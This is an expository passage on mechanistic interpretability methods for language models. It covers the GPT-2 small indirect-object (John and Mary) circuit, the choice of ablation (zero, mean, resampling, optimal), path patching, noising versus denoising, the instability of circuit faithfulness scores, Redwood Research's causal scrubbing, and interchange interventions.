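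This led to the hypothesis that the signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on. If so, almost everything else about the sentence should be able to change without harming the model's performance. Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name with those from sentences that kept the name on the same side of "and" but had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to a baseline in which those outputs were deleted. The distance between the occurrences had changed, so Wang and colleagues' suggestion fails this test.

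A more general signal, such as "this was the second name in the sentence", could also explain the 93%. To test this, the researchers made a much smaller change, replacing "and" with "alongside". The order of the names stayed the same, so a general signal should have come through intact, but the model kept only 43% of the logit difference. This is strong evidence against the general explanation. Still, 43% is well above zero, so some useful information evidently gets through without the word "and", and this remains unexplained.

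More recent work suggests that the original claim covers two situations that researchers should describe separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups, one for each order of the names. The groups shared many signals, but the signals reaching Name Mover 9.9 at the end of the sentence were very different and pointed in partly opposite directions. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that opposite ends of a single direction select the first or the second name.

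Franco and colleagues had a language model label the signals. When the right answer was the second of the two opening names, the key label was "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the first, as in the running example, the labels were vaguer and referred to words that complete a sequence or mirror an earlier element. They call these labels suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, averaging over both name orders, as Wang and colleagues did, would hide such a difference.

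### The other heads, and a test of the whole account

The position signal starts with heads that act at the second "Mary". Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "Mary". Induction Heads attend to the word just after it, relying on Previous Token Heads as in the "Mr D urs ley" example. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with their outputs on sentences that had different names in the same positions, the logit difference barely changed. These heads therefore seem to supply the name's position rather than the name itself, and the S-Inhibition Heads may get the name directly from the second "Mary".

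To check whether these roles held beyond sentences about two people, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. Of all 144 heads, the two main Previous Token Heads attended most to the preceding token. Two of the four Induction Heads were among the top five for attending to the token after an earlier occurrence, and two of the three Duplicate Token Heads were among the top three for attending to the earlier occurrence. The third Duplicate Token Head, 0.10, failed this test. On ordinary web text, it attended mostly to the current token, and to an earlier occurrence when the token was a repeated name, so the evidence supports only a narrower claim about this head.

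Wang and colleagues acknowledged that, for lack of time, they did not check whether the Duplicate Token Heads' QK matrices detect matching tokens or whether their OV matrices copy position. They also did not work out how the Induction Heads supply a position here instead of a next word. The circuit's remaining members are two Negative Name Mover Heads and eight Backup Name Mover Heads. The backup heads take over if the main Name Mover Heads are removed.

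Together, the roles describe an algorithm that finds the names, discards any that repeat and outputs the one that is left. If the model uses this algorithm, it should make more errors when the right answer also repeats, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John had a good day. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". On sentences like this, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned Mary instead of John, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

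The prediction came true, but it was not very demanding, because someone could have found these sentences without knowing anything about the circuit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. The model also still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time, although an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have had none left to output. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that when both names repeat, it is unclear which one the circuit should suppress. On these sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "John" as well as the second "Mary", a situation that the original prompts never produce and that Wang and colleagues' account of the heads does not cover.

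## Which intervention tests which claim?

To test a claim about a component, a researcher replaces all or part of its output and measures what changes. The result depends on the replacement value, which later components receive it, and the prompt. Two experiments that both "remove" the same head can therefore test different claims and give different results.

### What goes in the component's place

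In an invented example, a head writes a single number that later layers use to choose between two names. On half the prompts the head writes 11, and the model gives John a probability of 0.9 and Mary 0.1. On the other half it writes 9, and the two probabilities swap. The later layers subtract 10 from the number and multiply the result by 2.2 to get the John-minus-Mary logit difference. The table shows four ways to remove the head's information.

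| Replacement | Number the later layers receive | Average KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10.7 |
| The head's average output | 10 | 0.37 |
| Its output on another prompt, picked at random | 9 or 11 | 0.88 |
| The constant that does least damage | 10 | 0.37 |

All four replacements hide the same fact, which name is right, but the damage varies almost thirtyfold.

Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the component's output at all, including any part that is the same on every prompt. In the example, the later layers rely on a number near 10. Replacing it with zero changes the logit difference to −22, and the model predicts "Mary" with near certainty on every prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested that this may be because later components depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)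 uses zeros in its main experiments but repeats them with averages, because there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value for a component.

Mean ablation tests whether the part of a component's output that varies across a chosen set of prompts matters, so the claim depends on which prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because averaging over ordinary John and Mary prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information at each position.

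A component may never produce its average value. The head in the example averages 10 but writes only 9 or 11. Using the average is harmless when the later layers only subtract and multiply, but real MLPs and attention patterns are non-linear, and the average of many vectors may resemble none of them. Conmy and colleagues cite an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zeros and averages move a model too far from activations it could have.

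Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another input, which avoids this problem for the component itself. When the other input is a matched corrupted prompt, resampling is ordinary activation patching and tests only the difference between the two prompts. The new value can still contradict the outputs of other components. For example, one head's output might indicate that Mary is the repeated name while the other heads' outputs indicate John, a combination the model may never have encountered in training.

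Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the original information. Spoofing also occurs when a replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one. This is why random resampling does more damage in the table than substituting the average. Half the time, resampling gives the later layers the number for the wrong name.

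Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its output when component A always writes a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the prompts. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than a*. This includes random replacements, because their damage is the average over the constants they draw, and each constant does at least as much damage as a*. In practice, Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

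For the median head or MLP on the John and Mary task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling from random prompts and 33% as much as mean ablation. The argument for optimal ablation is that the excess damage is all spoofing, which would mean the older methods mostly measured side effects of the replacement. But optimal ablation measures only how well the rest of the model could do on these prompts without information from the component. It replaces the component's output with a constant fitted to help the model, so a small effect doesn't show that the model ignores the component in ordinary use.

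### Which route the effect takes

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route, so it tests whether one component affects another through that route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a formal way to state and test localization claims.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, saving every head's output.
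2. Run the original prompt again, but take the sending head's output from the second prompt. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and save what the receiving component now gets.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver this saved input. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 blocks every route through another head. Influence can still pass through MLPs, so a "direct" effect in this study means one that does not pass through any other head.

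Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Suppose patching all of A's output lowers the logit difference by 2. If patching only A's direct path to the output has no effect, A works through later components. If patching the direct path alone lowers the difference by 3, later components must be offsetting part of A's effect.

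### Where a head looks and what it copies

The receiver in path patching can be a single input of a head. Patching the query or the key changes where the head attends but not the content at each position, while patching the value does the opposite.

Replacing a head's query tests a claim about where the head attends, and replacing its values tests a claim about what it copies. Suppose a name-copying head puts 80% of its attention on "John" and 20% on "Mary", and adds three times each name's attention weight to that name's logit. It contributes 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 to the logit difference. If the researcher replaces the head's query with one from a prompt that repeats "John", and this reverses the attention, the contribution becomes −1.8. If the researcher instead replaces only the values with those from a prompt that begins with "Alice and Bob", the head still puts 80% of its attention on the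 first name's position, but it now adds 2.4 to the logit of "Alice" and 0.6 to the logit of "Bob".

Wang and colleagues patched the query, key and value inputs of the S-Inhibition Heads separately. The values mattered most, and no head had a significant direct effect through the queries. This supports the claim that the S-Inhibition Heads copy information that earlier heads wrote at the second "Mary". The Name Mover Heads instead depend on other heads mainly through their queries.

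*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used the same separation to study GPT-2 small's mistakes. The model occasionally prefers the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues' circuit usually gives the right answer on those prompts. On a test set with 225 of these errors, the circuit reproduced only 14% of them. Adding 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position, raised this to 75%.

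To see how the additions produced the wrong answers, the researchers patched the altered S-Inhibition signal into the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit and kept the keys and values fixed. The circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Patching only the Name Movers' keys at the right name caused the error on 35 prompts, and patching their keys anywhere else caused none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, either patch was enough by itself on at least 18 prompts.

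To find what had altered the signal, they then swapped in information from a prompt with a different object, such as "gave a snack to" in place of "gave a bone to". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore runs through these heads, although the experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters.

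### Two directions that can disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run, from denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour when everything else works normally, while denoising tests whether restoring that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

To compare effects, researchers usually divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

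- noising effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)
- denoising effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a score such as the logit difference, always for the same pair of names. An effect of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it accounted for the whole gap. In the role-swapping experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. By symmetry, the swapped prompts themselves should score about −3.55. The noising effect is then (3.55 + 3.16) / (3.55 + 3.55), or about 0.95.

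The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component combines them to produce a logit difference of 4 or 0. With AND, the difference is 4 only if both are 1, while with OR it is 4 if either is 1. The last row shows a sum in which each contributes 2.

| How A and B combine | Clean run with A corrupted | Noising effect of A | Corrupted run with A clean | Denoising effect of A |
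|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the AND case, A is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who used only denoising would conclude that A does nothing. In the OR case, A is sufficient but not necessary, so noising A alone would miss its role. ACDC uses noising, which is why it found only one of two interchangeable inputs in Conmy and colleagues' toy model. OR-like structures also occur in real models, such as when backup heads take over from a damaged one. The terms are easy to mix up, and a figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reverses them, pairing corrupted-into-clean patching with sufficiency and clean-into-corrupted patching with necessity.

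In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare the two to classify the edges. Edges that only noising finds belong to ANDs, edges that only denoising finds belong to ORs, and edges that both find belong to sums. This works only if the two searches are about equally strict, since otherwise some sums look like ANDs or ORs. In their experiments, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, while ANDs often joined paths with different functions that were all needed.

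Denoising is also biased towards late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron's output, because a clean output from the neuron already includes the results of the earlier steps.

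The usual sufficiency test for a whole circuit runs a clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that restoring the circuit's clean values in a corrupted run is a weaker check, because the clean signal can leak through connections that the circuit leaves out. If the researcher corrupts all the outside connections instead, the signal can reach the output only through the circuit.

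### Why the same circuit gets different scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. When they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with averages, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. Miller and colleagues reran this test with small changes to the procedure and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections, but their original test ablated whole heads at particular token positions, which left in place any other connections between the circuit's heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, still at particular positions, the median score rose well above 100%. They considered this test the closest match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, so the result is a problem for the claim that the circuit's connections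 reproduce the model's behaviour.

The score was also lower when the researchers resampled activations than when they replaced them with averages, clearly so for whole heads. Ablating at every token position lowered it too. The score rose as the researchers averaged over more prompts, and it differed between the two name orders.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating percentages first. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average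 can hide a poor match on many prompts.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being studied. They suggest replacing activations with zeros to include the mechanism by which the model decides that a name should come next. To study how the model then picks the name, they suggest replacing activations with their averages, which preserve what the prompts have in common.

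ACDC scored poorly on compiled models with corrupted prompts because Conmy and colleagues compared the circuits it found by resampling with a reference that was correct for replacing activations with zeros. A connection that carries only token positions counts as necessary when its activations are replaced with zeros, but not when they are resampled, because resampling leaves the positions unchanged. When Miller and colleagues used the reference that was correct for resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

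In 2026, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the scores are unstable. They scored four circuits for the John and Mary task on a scale where 1 is the full model's average logit difference and 0 is an empty circuit's. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

| Circuit | Averages | Resampling | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
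| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's circuits are the furthest from the full model with averages and the closest with resampling. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the circuits' size using resampling scores. The manual circuit matches the model better than ACDC's circuit does with averages or optimal constants, but worse with resampling. Its score of 0.956 is also a poor measure of whether it reproduces the model's particular mistakes. In that test, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

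Optimal constants may be a fairer basis for comparing circuits, but the evidence is not decisive. Li and Janson found that, with other replacements, optimised circuits smaller than the manual one did about 85% less damage than it did. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less. They count this in favour of their method because researchers had built the manual circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. But they are assuming that the manual circuit contains the right components, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to establish.

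*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* confirms that testing components and testing connections give different results, using the copying task on Pythia models. Keeping everything the chosen components send, instead of only the chosen edges, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Edges found with words of one frequency helped slightly more at that frequency than at others, but this advantage was statistically significant with resampled replacement values and not with average ones.

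The choice of replacement for a head's output can also change how single heads rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well the effect of removing one head at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.60 when the output was replaced with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with averages.

Some findings hold whichever replacement is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the heads they thought responsible, the model stopped adding the extra one and gave the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or values matched to each prompt. This finding is much safer than a claim that rests on the difference between 87% and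 95%.

### Matching the test to the claim

The table lists the intervention that most directly tests each kind of claim. To test what a component computes, the researcher must also predict the result of the patch, as interchange interventions and causal scrubbing require.

| Claim | Intervention |
|---|---|
| The model needs this component's output, including any constant part | Zero ablation |
| What varies in its output across these prompts matters | Mean ablation over those prompts |
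| It carries the difference between two prompts | Resampling from the matched prompt |
| The rest of the model does worse without its information, even with the best fixed substitute | Optimal ablation |
| The behaviour depends on it when everything else is normal | Corrupted value into a clean run |
| Restoring it is enough to bring the behaviour back | Clean value into a corrupted run |
| It affects a particular later component directly | Path patching between the two |
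| A given signal determines where the head attends | Patching that signal into the query or key only |
| The head copies a given kind of content | Patching the value only |
| These connections are enough for the behaviour | Corrupting all other connections in a clean run |

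## How can a claim about the information in each node be tested all at once?

A patching experiment usually tests one claim about one component or route. An explanation of a whole circuit makes many such claims, and it can fail even if each looks roughly right, because small errors build up. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test the claims together. The researcher writes down what information each node carries, and an algorithm replaces every activation with one that should work equally well if the explanation is right. If the model then does worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

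### A hypothesis as two graphs

Causal scrubbing explains an average over a dataset, usually the model's loss. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right answer, so lower is better. A hypothesis about how the model achieves its loss has three parts:

- **G** is a graph of the model's own computation, including the final step that calculates the loss. The researcher can redraw this graph, for example by splitting the residual stream into one term per head, as long as the output stays the same on every input in the dataset.
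- **I** is a simpler graph, the interpretation. Its nodes compute features that a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- **c** maps each node of I to its own node in G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the matching nodes.

Any node of G that the mapping leaves out counts as unimportant. The mapping commits the researcher only to the claim that if two inputs give the same value at a node of I, their activations at the matching node of G are interchangeable. It doesn't specify how an activation encodes a feature. This is weaker than claiming that a head computes a particular feature, since "greater than 3" and "not greater than 3" sort inputs into the same two groups and would get the same score.

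If the S-Inhibition Heads carry only the position of the repeated name, scrubbing could replace their outputs with those from any sentence where the repeated name is in the same position. Wang and colleagues made one such replacement, using sentences with unrelated names. This lowered the logit difference, which counts against the hypothesis.

### Scrubbing a toy model by hand

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a model that receives three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C each take all three numbers as input, and node D takes the outputs of A, B and C. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of these is true (a logical OR). The hypothesis also holds that node C and the third number don't matter.

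Here is one pass of the algorithm. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) come from the original example, and the others are invented.

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), whose label is "true". The pass will end by scoring the model against this label.
2. The OR is true for this input, so D can stand in for any input with a true OR. Pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
3. The first number of (8, 0, 4) is greater than 3, so A can take its first number from any input with that property, say (9, 3, 2). A's other two numbers don't matter and come from a random input, say (2, 7, 1). A therefore runs on 9, 7 and 1.
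4. The second number of (8, 0, 4) is not greater than 3. B takes its second number from another input like that, say (1, 2, 9), and its other two from a random input, say (3, 1, 5). B runs on 3, 2 and 5.
5. C runs on any input at all.
6. D combines the three outputs, and the last node calculates the loss against the label "true".

The algorithm repeats this many times and averages the loss. Both numbers were greater than 3 in the reference input, but after step 2 only the first has to be, because D's output is supposed to carry only the OR.

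If the hypothesis is right, A still signals yes, B signals no, D outputs "true", and the loss hardly changes. Suppose instead that A checks whether the first number is greater than 6. The full model still gets (8, 0, 4) right. But scrubbing can replace the 8 with a 5, because the two are equivalent under the hypothesis. A and B then both signal no, the model outputs "false", and the loss rises.

All the unimportant inputs to a node come from the same random example, as A's 7 and 1 did. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. A co-author later asked in a comment whether the team could have used something simpler than this recursive procedure. The answer was probably no, because giving a whole explanation a single score requires making every intervention at once.

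### Testing an explanation of a parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each. The researchers had already studied it by hand, and they divided their account of how it works into three claims.

The first claim is that only three heads send important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Head 2.1 checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening one, which rules out strings such as "())(".

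The second claim is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information only from the first parenthesis's position, where an earlier head has written the proportion of opening parentheses in the string. The third claim is that head 2.1 reads every position, and that what matters at each one is whether the string from that position to the end has more opening than closing parentheses.

The researchers scored each combination by the share of performance it recovered:

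recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when the labels are randomly reassigned among the strings. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not change the average loss.

| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The first claim alone recovered 93%. An earlier version, which left out the check on the opening parenthesis, recovered 88%. The omission was not obvious from that result, and the researchers saw it clearly only when they compared the two versions.

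Scores fell as the claims became more specific because a more specific claim permits more replacements. With all three claims, the model's parts ran on up to 51 different strings at once, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. One position that wrongly signals a problem can be enough for head 2.1 to classify the whole string as unbalanced, so even a small mistake in the third claim lowers the score a lot when the algorithm draws a replacement for each position separately.

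### Testing the standard account of induction

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text, as in the "Mr D urs ley" example. The researchers studied two such heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, using web text that ended at tokens after which copying an earlier sequence often helps predict what follows. Replacing the two heads' outputs with values from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this gap each hypothesis closed.

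The simple hypothesis, which followed the standard account, was that the induction heads' queries and values come only from the token embeddings, and their keys only from what a first-layer head copies from the preceding token. Redwood Research found that this hypothesis recovered just 35% of the gap. The researchers then allowed more information through, one step at a time. In the table, the first three columns each show the result of scrubbing only one kind of input to the heads, and the last shows the result of scrubbing all three.

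| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through the current and preceding tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The preceding-token head sometimes attends elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

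Using three tokens lets the heads match a longer sequence before copying what followed it. The next refinement concerns three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Each copy has the same embedding as the current token, so these heads produce much the same output wherever the copies are. The researchers therefore kept the output each head would produce if it attended only to the current token, and randomised the rest of its output.

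Accounts of this work usually give 86% for the final hypothesis, but some give 89%. The extra three points come from the last row. The head that normally attends to the preceding token behaves differently in some places, such as after a curly apostrophe or the word "a". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped the head's attention only within each group. The 86% figure leaves out this rule, which they considered clearly imperfect.

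They could also have stopped at 91%, which they reached by not scrubbing what the unusual first-layer heads contribute to the queries and keys. They preferred the lower-scoring hypothesis because it made a more specific claim about those heads. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows which hypothesis was tested. For example, a researcher could propose that every detail of every activation matters. That hypothesis would explain nothing, but it would recover 100% because it permits no real replacements.

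Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, later reviewed the work and concluded that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The 35% figure supports this for the model they tested. Shlegeris also said the team had used the method on the John and Mary circuit, with what he called mediocre results.

### Predicting how the output should change

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention makes a replacement that should usually change the output, and the researcher works out the new output in advance. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* explains interchange interventions with a small network that adds three numbers and has three internal neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, L1 holds the third, and the network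 then adds these two values.

1. Work through the hypothesised algorithm on 1, 3 and 5. The intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Do the same for 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Return to the first input, but change the intermediate sum from 4 to 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5, but give L3 the value it had on 4, 5 and 6.
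5. Check whether the network outputs 14.

If the network gives the predicted output, this is evidence that L3 serves as the intermediate sum. The researcher repeats the procedure with other pairs of inputs, and the share of cases in which the network gives the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This score can be low even for a network that always adds correctly, if the network adds in a different way from the one hypothesized.

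Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning when they swapped the S-Inhibition Heads' signal to test whether the Name Movers copy names.

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind interchange interventions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

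To compare the two models, the researcher assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable in the algorithm, along with a way to translate their values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the translation covers,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω turns it into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting values into the algorithm's. If L3 stores a tenth of the sum, for example, then setting L3 to 0.9 in the network corresponds to setting the sum to 9 in the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

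Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction of this kind can simplify a network by omitting variables, merging several variables into one, or treating different values as the same. In the adding network, the hypothesis omits L2. To claim that a head carries only a name's position is to treat its outputs for different names as the same value.

Language models rarely represent a concept in a single neuron, so Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to features spread across overlapping groups of neurons. The researcher re-expresses the activations in new variables, swaps the value of one, and converts the result back into activations. The same framework covers path patching, sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing.

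Interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker standard than the full definition because it compares only final outputs, while the definition also requires intermediate values to match. Measuring it requires a hypothesis about which neurons correspond to which variables, and there are enormously many possible pairings. Stanford AI Lab suggests using other tools to narrow the choices, such as probes, which are small models trained to read a feature from a network's activations.

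### The same network under both methods

Three hypothetical versions of the adding network also show what each method can detect. All three add correctly and keep the third number in L1. In the first, L3 holds the sum of the other two numbers and nothing uses L2, as the hypothesis claims. In the second, L3 holds the first number and L2 the second. In the third, L2 holds the sum and nothing uses L3.

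The table gives each network's output on 1, 3 and 5 after three replacements. The numbers 2, 2 and 8 are a suitable source for scrubbing L3, because the first two also add up to 4.

| Network | L3 from (2, 2, 8) | L3 from (2, 2, 8) and L2 from (4, 5, 6) | L3 from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the hypothesis | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| L3 holds the sum | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| L3 and L2 hold one number each | 10 | 12 | 12 |
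| L2 holds the sum | 9 | 14 | 9 |

Replacing L3 with an equivalent value shows that the hypothesis is wrong about the second network. The same test misses the error in the third network, where nothing uses L3 and replacing it can't change the output. Causal scrubbing detects that error because it also replaces L2, which is unimportant under the hypothesis, with a value from a random input. The interchange intervention in the last column detects it without changing L2, because the output stays at 9 when it should have changed to 14.

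A reader of the causal scrubbing post suggested adding replacements that should change the model's behaviour. One reply said this might be a good idea, but that such a replacement can put the model into a state it would never normally reach, where a correct explanation of its normal behaviour might fail the test. Scrubbing mixes inputs too, so it can also produce unusual states. But the values it supplies to a node agree with one another on every feature that matters under the hypothesis, which a deliberately contradictory replacement does not guarantee.

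Interchange interventions also require the hypothesis to predict the output. This is easy for addition and manageable for John and Mary sentences, where the answer is one of two names. But nobody can write an algorithm that predicts the next word of ordinary web text as well as a language model does. Causal scrubbing can still test a partial account of how a model predicts such text, as it did for induction, because it uses the hypothesis only to decide which activations are interchangeable.

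### Exact matches, missing inputs and cost

Causal scrubbing permits a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value at a node of the interpretation. This works well for yes-or-no features but badly for continuous ones. If a head encodes the proportion of opening parentheses, its outputs for 0.50 and 0.51 should be nearly interchangeable, but the algorithm doesn't swap them. Redwood Research acknowledged that requiring perfect matches is inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that recover well under 100% of the loss, as researchers do. The team experimented with a version that allows approximate swaps, but had not settled basic questions such as how to combine two hypotheses.

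The dataset may also contain no suitable replacement. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about text with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Web text probably contains only one such sequence, so the algorithm can only replace it with itself, which doesn't test the hypothesis. Researchers could write or generate matching inputs instead of searching for them.

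The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input separately, so that an early head can run on one input for one later head and on a different input for another. An interpretation with ten layers of three nodes, each connected to every node in the next layer, has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, paths through the layers.

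A good score does not prove a hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that improvements on some inputs can cancel out damage on others.

### What does it mean to recover 72%?

The 72% score for the full account of the parenthesis checker depends heavily on the choice of 0% baseline, which here is the model's loss with shuffled labels. The original model's loss was 0.0003 with the correct labels and 4.30 with shuffled labels, and the scrubbed model's loss was about 1.2. The shuffled loss is so high because the model is nearly always certain of its answer, and confident wrong answers produce a very high loss.

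Only 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. On the researchers' scale, that loss would count as recovering about 87%, so the full account scores worse than a constant guess.

The researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison but maintained that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed model stays very confident even when scrubbing makes it wrong, so its loss exaggerates how much information scrubbing removed. They expected that rescaling its confidence would bring its loss below that of a constant guess. Their other results partly support this. With the first two claims, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, almost the same as the constant guess, but classified 87% of the strings correctly. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right only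 74% of the time, so the explanation evidently captured something that the loss did not show.

The 86% for induction can't be compared with the 88% for parentheses because 0% means something different in each score. For induction, 0% is the loss when the induction heads receive activations from unrelated text.

A few months after publication, one of the authors called their earlier confidence about such percentages a substantial mistake and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation scoring 95% was basically correct. An explanation with a score as low as the team's could be good enough for safety work or so incomplete as to be useless. The author proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

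In his review, Shlegeris still thought the score was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he doubted that researchers would ever produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models, and thought nobody had yet. The results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, which he was glad about. He suggested that others had made little use of the method partly because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

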